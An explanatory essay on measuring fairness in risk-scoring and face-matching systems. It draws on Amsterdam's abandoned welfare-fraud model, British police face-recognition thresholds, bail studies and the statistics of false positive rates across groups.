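Investigations probably rose because the model's scores overstated the risk in live applications, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low. The model was trained on data in which at least half the cases were worth investigating. If only 7% of live applications were worth investigating, and they otherwise resembled the training cases, a score of 0.56 would mean a real risk of about 9%. The cost weight w would then be about 0.1, rather than the 1.3 implied by taking the threshold at face value, so one missed case would count as much as ten needless investigations.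 These numbers are only illustrative, because past investigations mostly covered applications that already looked suspicious. Still, Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this part of the problem.

The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality once the city used the model on applicants unlike those in past investigations. That doesn't easily explain the change between men and women, because the city never reweighted by sex, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in testing. The applicants may have changed between the test and the pilot, or staff may have judged live cases by a different standard.

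Chance may also have contributed to the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants. A larger pilot could have helped show whether the reversal was real, which is an argument for the extra year of testing that some of the team wanted.

### Why the city stopped

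Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

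The decision sent applications back to caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. But the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model, which led to more investigations and was not much more reliable at finding errors. Opponents on the Participation Council didn't think comparing the model with caseworkers settled whether the city should use it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory too, but she and other advocates wanted the city to spend its effort on problems such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living.

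The city's leadership did not give up on algorithms in general. In October 2023, weeks before Groot Wassink's announcement, the city executive told the regional audit office that a ban was undesirable and unnecessary. Its letter, City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and agreed with the auditors that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. But the policy adviser Harry Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

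### Does reducing one disparity always increase another?

Lighthouse Reports presents it as mathematically guaranteed that, when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The theorems on conflicting fairness tests show only that certain measures cannot all be equal at once. A model that is far from equal on all of them may still be able to improve on all of them.

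For example, suppose better data had halved the first model's wrongful flags and missed cases in both groups, with the base rates unchanged.

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | Half as many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |
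| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 7.4 points |

Every gap in the table shrinks. The theorems limit this improvement, but the first model was far from that limit. Even a flawless model would flag 12.7 percentage points more of the non-Dutch applicants, because that is the difference between the base rates.

The claim applies better when the city keeps the predictions as they are and changes only whom it flags. Non-Dutch applicants had the higher false positive rate but the lower false discovery rate. Raising the threshold for flagging them would remove the least certain flags first, so a larger share of the remaining flags would be correct and the gap in false discovery rates would widen. Even then, the gaps in false positive rates and in the share flagged would both narrow. And if one group had had the higher rate on both error measures, raising its threshold could have reduced both gaps.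 The trade-off in Amsterdam's reweighting therefore doesn't show that every remedy would have involved one.

The harm to parents is also weaker evidence than it seems for Lighthouse Reports' claim that trade-offs between groups are unavoidable. The data show only that one way of reducing the nationality gap widened the gap for parents. The city had not looked at parenthood, so it had no chance to find an alternative that avoided this.

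### Limits of the audit and later developments

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall picture was the same. Accounts of the pilot differ. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving the city with nothing to compare it with.

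Amsterdam has since planned to look for bias in its ordinary enforcement. Its 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. These checks would show how often people who are not under suspicion have made errors, which past investigations could not show. By June 2025 the city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times.

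The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), an article in a Dutch local-government magazine, reports that Amnesty wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms throughout government and wants agencies to stop using them even before a ban takes effect. Such a ban would rule out a second Smart Check but would not change caseworkers' own screening.

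## What happened when British police raised a face-matching threshold?

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that their face-matching software made more false matches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold for everyone, a simpler remedy than Amsterdam's reweighting. This greatly reduced the bias, but they reversed the change the next month because searches were producing too few possible suspects.

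### How a search works

The software searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results, police submit a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and the software returns the photographs that look most similar. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

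If the unknown person is in the database, the search should return their photograph. If not, it should return nothing, and anyone it does return is innocent of whatever the person in the picture did. The measure of this second kind of error is the *false positive identification rate*:

searches for absent people that return a candidate / all searches for absent people.

The software gives every pair of faces a similarity score, and police can set a threshold that a photograph must reach before the search returns it.

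### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software, which comes from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

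With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns a photograph of someone else. The table gives the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False positive identification rate* | | | | | |
| All | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
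| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| *People in the database correctly found* | | | | | |
| All | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| White | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
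| Black | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for black subjects was 5.5% overall, but 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. An audit that looked only at ethnicity would have missed this difference. The rate also differed by age. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

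The gap between black women and black men is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio of the black rate to the white rate is less reliable, because the white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false match. The true ratio could be much lower or higher than the roughly 140 calculated from these figures. The ratio also grows as the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8, while the difference between the two rates falls from 39 percentage points to about 5. The COMPAS rates changed in the same way when ProPublica raised its cutoff.

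Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches, and with them the gap in false positive rates, so predictive equality held exactly. But it also opened a gap in detection rates. The software now found 98% of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the black ones.

At 0.85, both kinds of error were fairly low in every group. A threshold of 0.85 for Asian people and black women and 0.8 for everyone else would have done better still. No group's false positive identification rate would have exceeded 1.2%, and the software would have found at least 98% of each group. But police would have to guess the unknown person's race, and separate racial thresholds are probably unlawful in Britain.

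These figures come from good photographs and a small database. Real searches often use poor images and cover about 100 times as many photographs, so a person who isn't in the database has many more chances to resemble someone who is. The false positive identification rate could therefore be considerably higher in police use than in the laboratory at the same threshold.

### The change and its reversal

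The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold after the 2024 warning, which came from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council went back to the lower threshold. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex.

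The public did not learn of this for more than a year. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists what threshold forces were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the police setting produced a correct match over 99% of the time when the person was in the database. Compared with the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The exact setting matters because the false positive identification rate for black women was 9.9% at 0.8 and 38.5% at 0.75.

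The Home Office also says the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This is hard to reconcile with the test, in which black subjects had a higher false positive rate than white subjects at every threshold below 0.9, although the difference at 0.85 was small enough to be due to chance.

### What weight does the reversal imply?

Going back to the lower threshold meant accepting more false matches in exchange for more correct ones, so it implies a limit on the cost weight w. Out of every 100 searches, 42 returned a possible match at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. Suppose a share x of those 42 included the right person and the rest returned only innocent people. The lower threshold is then worth using if

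w × 42 × (1 − x) ≤ 42 × x, which means w ≤ x / (1 − x).

If one in ten of the lost matches was correct, the reversal makes sense only if a false match is at most a ninth as bad as a missed one. If nine in ten were correct, it makes sense even if a false match is nine times as bad. The published figures don't include x and fit either case, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not by itself show that the police put a low weight on false matches.

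| Out of 100 searches | Mostly false matches lost | Mostly correct matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database | 15.2 | 50 |
| Correct matches, lower threshold | 15.2 | 45 |
| False matches only, lower threshold | 40.8 | 11 |
| Correct matches, higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| False matches only, higher threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Share of lost matches that were correct | 3% | 74% |
| Highest w that justifies the reversal | 0.03 | 2.8 |

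The first situation assumes that the higher threshold was 0.9 and that searches using it found 92% of the people in the database, as in the laboratory. Almost all the leads the police lost would then have been false. In the second situation, real images are so much worse than the laboratory's that the higher threshold also rejects most correct matches. The complaints from forces fit either situation, because officers with fewer leads might object whether or not the lost leads were correct.

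The police could narrow this down by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the offender appears. Solved cases may have clearer images than unsolved ones, but even a rough count would be more informative than the total number of matches.

The harm of a false match also depends on whether the operator spots it. If so, the operator loses a few minutes. Otherwise, an innocent person's name may be sent to a detective. A sensible w therefore depends on how reliable the human checks are. Counting each search once also ignores innocent people who are returned alongside the right person.

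Pete Fussey, a professor who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". For good photographs, the laboratory's results suggest the answer is no. If half of all searches were for people in the database, a threshold of 0.85 would have a lower total cost than 0.8 for any w above about 0.6, and than 0.9 for any w below about 27. It is unknown whether a similarly good compromise exists for blurred CCTV images.

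### A gap that better software can close

In Broward County, a large part of the gap in false positive rates reflects a difference in recorded base rates. A more accurate score would narrow the gap, but nobody can predict individual behaviour well enough to close it.

Face matching differs from forecasting because two photographs already either show the same person or don't, and good ones usually contain enough detail to tell. The test also removed the most obvious differences between groups, since it counted only searches for people who weren't in the database, and the database held about the same number of photographs from each group. The gap arose because the software gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some groups than in others. A better matcher can lower those scores without missing more of the people who are in the database. The theorems on conflicting fairness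 tests don't apply to perfect prediction, and face matching can come close to that with good images.

Better software already exists. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The Home Office has also bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. According to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*, the laboratory found no differences in how Idemia's software performed across demographic groups.

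The Home Office says more cautiously that the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Cognitec's software also had a setting, 0.9, with no demographic variation in false matches, but it found noticeably fewer people at that setting. The replacement will solve the problem only if it still finds enough people, from both poor and good images, at the setting where its error rates are equal.

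Good software can also have a false match rate many times higher for one group than for another. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a finding about the best-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false match rate was 358 times as high for West African women older than 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. If both rates are tiny, this may affect very few people, but a police force that runs hundreds of thousands of searches would need to know the actual rates.

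### The people in the database

When a risk score leads to a wrongful detention, the person harmed is the one the software scored. A false match in a database search instead harms the innocent person whose photograph is returned, who may become a suspect. The person in the CCTV image is not in the database and, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, is not directly affected.

The false positive identification rate differs from the false positive rate that predictive equality compares, because its denominator is searches rather than innocent people who could be flagged. Suppose police run 1,000 searches in each of two groups for people who aren't in the database, and 2% of the searches in each group return one innocent person from the same group. Both groups have the same rate, with 20 false matches each. But if the database holds 100,000 people from the first group and 20,000 from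 the second, an innocent person in the database has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being returned in the first group and a 1 in 1,000 chance in the second.

The laboratory found that most false candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person searched for, so the risk also depends on whom the police search for. It estimated who would be returned at a threshold of 0.7 if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales.

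| | Share of searches | Share of innocent people returned as the top match |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false matches is nine times their share of the searches. But if the police searched for all six groups equally often, black women would make up 37% of the false matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than the software's bias. Equal error rates would not protect a group that the police search for unusually often.

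Wrongful arrests can add to the risk of a false match by putting innocent people's photographs in the database. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton. Thames Valley Police arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, and held him for almost ten hours. The software had matched him with a man on CCTV who, Choudhury said, looked about ten years younger. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and police have now taken another photograph of him.

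The force told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software, but also said that officers had made their own visual comparison. The case shows that human checks can miss a false match, but one case can't show whether the software would have made the same mistake with a white man. The police chiefs' documents had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, which elected police commissioners attributed more to luck than to design.

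### The inspection and the planned law

The Home Office responded to the laboratory's findings partly by asking the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches. The inspectorate published its report on November 11, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did too little checking before acting on a match, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that users submitted blurred images, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

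These findings weaken the defence that human review makes the software's bias harmless. They also suggest that deleting those photographs would help without a change of threshold, by removing from the pool people who should never have been at risk of a false match.

CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% recorded before the threshold change, but the newer figure may include searches of other databases, so it is weak evidence about the current threshold.

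The government announced new legislation on November 4, a week before the inspectorate's report. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an independent watchdog will oversee police use of the technology and could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The government will also write a legal code of practice and require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The new framework will be introduced through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

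The same announcement calls the replacement software "without bias", a stronger claim than the Home Office made in 2025. Forces can start using it in 2027, although the Home Office had expected it to be in operation in 2026.

The announcement does not specify which error rates the bias tests must compare, how large a gap would be acceptable or what threshold the testers must use. Cognitec's software would pass a test of false matches at a threshold of 0.9 and fail one at 0.8. A test will therefore reveal little about the risk to innocent people unless it uses the same threshold as police forces. The Home Office and the police chiefs have declined to disclose that threshold.

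## Can false positive rates be measured when true outcomes are partly hidden?

The National Physical Laboratory could calculate false positive rates for face matching because it knew which volunteers were in the database. Courts, banks and welfare offices usually have records only of people who were caught, and they treat everyone else as innocent. The denominator of the false positive rate is the number of innocent people, so every offence missing from the records distorts the rate.

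### When arrests stand in for crimes

Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome *label bias*. They note that police often arrest white and black people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. If a flagged person commits a crime and nobody records it, the flag is wrongly counted as a false positive. Wrongful arrests of flagged people can also make false positives look like correct flags.

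Suppose that groups E and F each have 1,000 members, 400 of whom commit a crime. In each group, the system flags 240 of the 400 offenders. It also flags 180 of the 600 innocent people in group E and 120 of the 600 in group F, so the true false positive rates are 30% and 20%. An auditor who has only arrest records would not be measuring these rates.

| What police record | FPR, group E | FPR, group F | Gap |
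|---|---|---|---|
| Every crime and nothing else | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 80% of crimes in E, 50% in F | 33.5% | 30% | 3.5 points |
| 50% of crimes in E, 80% in F | 37.5% | 24.7% | 12.8 points |
| 80% of crimes in E, 50% in F, plus wrongful arrests of 60 flagged people in E | 27.1% | 30% | −2.9 points |

The measured gap can be smaller or larger than the true one, or point the wrong way. If police are equally likely to record a crime whether or not the system flagged the offender, and make no wrongful arrests, then

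measured FPR = (1 − m) × true FPR + m × (1 − FNR),

where m is the share of people with no recorded crime who did commit one. Any useful system flags offenders more often than innocent people, so unrecorded crimes raise the measured rate. They raise it most in the group whose crimes police miss most often. Heavy policing of one group can therefore make that group's false positive rate look comparatively low, even though the extra arrests also tend to raise its members' risk scores.

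Nobody can work out m from arrest records alone, and Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution. Predicting only arrests for violence, as in the Broward County experiments, probably reduces the bias. However, flagging someone who would commit a burglary but no violent crime then counts as a false positive.

### Defendants who stay in jail

Even if crime records were perfect, there would be a second problem, called *selective labels*. A court learns whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if it releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant is honest only if it opens the account. Suppose judges had already jailed 90 of the 180 innocent people whom the system flags in group E, and 20 of the 420 innocent people it doesn't flag. An auditor who looked only at released defendants would find 90 false positives among 490 innocent people, a rate of 18%, when the rate among all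 600 innocent people is 30%.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) presents a way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The study measures misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The city assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so judges who work in the same court at the same times see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others.

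If a judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the base rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges would have jailed. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues plotted the release rate of each of 268 judges against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, separately for black and white defendants. Misconduct tended to rise with the release rate. They then extended the curves to a release rate of 100% to estimate each group's base rate.

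The base rate is the missing piece, because it gives the total number of innocent defendants. Subtracting the innocent people whom judges released leaves those whom they jailed:

FPR = 1 − release rate × (1 − misconduct rate among the released) / (1 − base rate).

Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants. Among those released, the misconduct rate was 26.6% for white defendants and 33.2% for black defendants. The false positive rates below are calculated from these raw figures, so they are approximate.

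| How the base rate is estimated | Base rate, white | Base rate, black | FPR, white | FPR, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 15% | 23% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 17% | 23% |
| Flexible local curve | 34.6% | 43.6% | 14% | 18% |
| Assume no jailed defendant would have misbehaved | 20.4% | 23.1% | 29% | 40% |
| Assume every jailed defendant would have | 43.7% | 53.6% | 0% | 0% |

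Black defendants have the higher false positive rate under all three curves, by about 4 to 8 percentage points depending on the curve. Without a curve, the records are compatible with any rate from 0% to 29% for white defendants and from 0% to 40% for black defendants (last two rows), so they can't show which rate is higher.

Arnold and colleagues tested the approach on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for every defendant with a simple model based on record and charge. They extended the curves using only data from released defendants and compared the results with the true averages. The flexible curve's margin of error included the true figure for black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is encouraging, although jailed defendants' real behaviour might not follow the same curve as their predicted behaviour.

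### From judges to an algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the method to a risk model they had trained on released defendants without using race as an input. They set the model to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. To apply the method, they also had to estimate, for each race, the share of defendants whom the model would release and who would misbehave, which they did by extending a second set of curves.

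Their main result is that the model would release white defendants 8 percentage points more often than black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This figure is a weighted average of two gaps, and only one of them concerns predictive equality. Their estimates imply the following rates:

| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not misbehave, but the model recommends jail (FPR) | 15% | 17% | 2.5 points |
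| Would misbehave, but the model recommends release (FNR) | 65% | 49% | 16 points |

Most of the 8 points therefore comes from white defendants whom the model would release even though they would misbehave. The gap in false positive rates was statistically significant only when Arnold and colleagues set the model to release far fewer people. Someone concerned mainly with defendants who would not misbehave would find this model much closer to equal than the 8-point figure suggests.

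Ignoring the jailed defendants would have lowered the 8-point figure by only 1.2 points. That is reassuring for New York, where judges released nearly three quarters of defendants. The error could be much larger where courts jail most defendants, or for the false positive rate alone.

The method depends on having many decision-makers who differ in leniency and receive similar cases. A bank that applies one automatic cutoff lacks this variation, but it could accept a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and learn their outcomes. The method also does not correct label bias. These studies count a new arrest as misconduct, so if police arrest innocent black defendants more often, the estimated base rate for black defendants is too high.

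In *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) instead built a statistical model that jointly estimates who would reoffend or miss court and the error rates of risk tools and judges. They estimated judges' wrongful detention rates at 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for black defendants, far above the New York estimates. Differences between courts may explain part of the difference from New York, but estimates of what jailed defendants would have done always rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

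Selective labels also affect the model, which normally learns only from people whom judges released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, built a model that corrects for this. They also adjusted each input, such as prior convictions, to remove the average difference between black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A conventional model gave black defendants average risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential. The new model removed that gap and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%, but equal average scores don't guarantee equal false positive rates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute the gain in accuracy to the correction for hidden outcomes, so it isn't evidence that fairness adjustments alone improve accuracy.

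### Rates built on few people

A false positive rate is uncertain when it comes from few innocent people, however large the whole dataset is. Its standard error is roughly

√(FPR × (1 − FPR) / number of innocent people).

| Innocent people in the group | Wrongly flagged | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 17% to 24% |
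| 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 19% to 21% |

ProPublica's comparison in Broward County included enough people to estimate the gap in false positive rates fairly precisely. Among the 1,795 black and 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest, the gap was 21 points, with an uncertainty range of about 18 to 25. Many audits have too little data to detect smaller gaps reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 25%, an auditor needs about 1,100 innocent people in each group.

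Comparing the highest and lowest measured false positive rates among many small groups tends to exaggerate the disparity. If ten groups each contain 50 innocent people and all have a true rate of 20%, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by about 17 percentage points on average, by chance.

One of the tiny groups in Narla's COMPAS test data had only one person, so its error rate could only be 0% or 100%. One model tested on this data had an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the worst possible value. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people removed only eight of the 1,235 people but reduced the gap to 0.296.

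A minimum group size of 30 is still low if half of those people are guilty, because a false positive rate based on 15 innocent people is very imprecise. Excluding small groups also means that nobody checks whether the system treats them fairly. Combining several years of data and publishing the confidence interval seems better where possible.

### A significance test on the wrong rate

Significance tests can help separate real gaps from chance, but only if the auditor tests the right rate and calculates the uncertainty correctly. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models on the US National Institute of Justice's data on former prisoners and tested the models against more than a dozen fairness criteria, including predictive equality.

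In that study, "positive" means predicted not to reoffend, so the "false positive rate" is the share of reoffenders whom the model predicted would not reoffend. This is the false negative rate when "positive" means flagged. The gap affecting people who did not reoffend is reported under "equal opportunity" and is considerably larger.

| Model | Gap tested as "predictive equality" | Gap in wrongful flags among people who did not reoffend |
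|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Random forest | 2.9 points | 8.8 points |
| Gradient boosting | 2.2 points | 5.4 points |

Positive numbers mean black people fared worse. Logistic regression wrongly flagged black people 4.2 percentage points more often than white people, but a reader who relied on the label would think it satisfied predictive equality.

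The significance tests also look unreliable. Joshi split the data into 250 parts, tested each model on one part at a time, and compared the 250 results for each race. The test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 usually counts as significant. Joshi reports values between 30 and 53 for the three larger gaps in the middle column. Joshi gives the sample size as 250,000, but the counts in the tables add up to about 25,750, and in a sample of that size the values should be roughly a tenth as large.

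Most of the gaps would probably still be significant after such a correction. The exception is logistic regression's gap of 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, although Joshi calls it statistically significant "reverse discrimination". Even a trivial gap can be significant in a very large sample, and a serious gap can go undetected in a small one, so an auditor should always also report the gap's size and margin of error.

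### Gaps hidden inside groups

Equal rates by race and equal rates by sex can conceal very unequal rates for combinations of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example. A system flags every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If race, sex and guilt are all unrelated and evenly split, these are the false positive rates:

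| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit that checked race and sex separately would find perfect equality. The British face-matching test showed a less extreme version of this problem, since the overall rate for black people concealed a large difference between women and men. Kearns and colleagues call the problem *fairness gerrymandering*, whether or not anyone causes it deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied the requirement for each trait separately but violated it for combinations of traits.

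Nobody can demand equal rates for every possible subgroup. Any imperfect system has a false positive rate of 100% among the innocent people it wrongly flagged, and those people are also a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected traits, such as "black and female". For each one they require

share of the population that is innocent and in the subgroup × |subgroup's FPR − overall FPR| ≤ γ,

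where γ is the tolerance. The left side is the number of wrongful flags above or below what the overall rate would produce, divided by the population. Suppose there are 100,000 people, the overall rate is 20% and γ is 0.003. A subgroup with 1,000 innocent members could then have a rate of 50%, which means 300 more wrongful flags than expected. One with 20,000 innocent members could have a rate of only 21.5%, which also means 300 more.

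The weighting by size avoids flagging rates that nobody can estimate reliably, but it also gives small minorities little protection. In this example, a subgroup with fewer than 300 innocent members could have a false positive rate of 100% and still pass.

The number of subgroups grows very quickly with the number of traits, and 18 yes-or-no traits already give 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues therefore turn the search into a prediction problem. The auditor looks only at innocent people and tries to predict whom the system flagged using their protected traits alone. If a simple rule predicts this well enough, the people it picks out form a subgroup with an unusually high or low false positive rate. The auditor doesn't need to see the system's other inputs.

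Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can find a violation every time one exists. Ordinary regression often finds violations in practice, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system is fair.

Kearns and colleagues also use the auditor during training. In each round, it searches for the worst-treated subgroup, and the learner then adjusts its model to reduce that violation while keeping errors low. The final system selects at random among the models from all the rounds. They tested this method on 1,994 American communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime and treating 18 mostly race-related characteristics as protected. The most accurate system had an error rate of about 12% and a violation of 0.025, equivalent to about 50 communities. Reducing the violation to zero raised the error rate to about 21%,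 compared with 30% for a system that never predicts high crime.

That is a large loss of accuracy, but it comes from data on communities rather than individuals, and from a much stricter requirement than equal rates for two groups. Kearns and colleagues also measured error and fairness on the same data they used for training. An auditor who finds a badly treated subgroup by searching through thousands should check that subgroup's false positive rate on records not used in the search, because such a search will turn up some large gaps by chance.

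## Is an unequal false positive rate unfair in itself?

Even if perfect records showed that innocent people in one group were twice as likely to be flagged as innocent people in another, it would still be an open question whether the system had wronged anyone. Much of the disagreement is about whether fairness depends on what people actually did (or would do) or on what the decision-maker could know about them.

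### The claim of the innocent

The case for predictive equality starts from the idea that two people who have done nothing wrong have equally strong claims not to be punished, so they should run the same risk of wrongful punishment. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, mentions a stronger principle proposed by Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, that every person should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. Predictive equality requires only that the average risk for innocent people be the same in each group.

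Unequal false positive rates seem unfair in themselves when everyone knows the facts. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long imagines a caving trip for people under six feet tall. Fifty men and 100 women qualify, but there is room for only 120 of them. The fair solution is a lottery in which each person has the same one in five chance of missing out. A lottery that gave men a higher chance of missing out would be plainly unfair.

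Long thinks cases like this explain the appeal of predictive equality but are misleading. The trip's organiser knows who qualifies, but a judge doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble. The judge can only estimate each person's risk, and innocent people can have very different risks.

### Hellman's grounds for suspicion

Hellman gives a different reason why error rates matter to fairness. Equal predictive values, the standard Northpointe preferred, help an official decide what to believe about someone with a given score. But fairness is mostly about how to treat people, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. After a bat gets into a house, a doctor may treat a baby for rabies while thinking infection very unlikely, because missing a case would be fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him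 in a criminal one.

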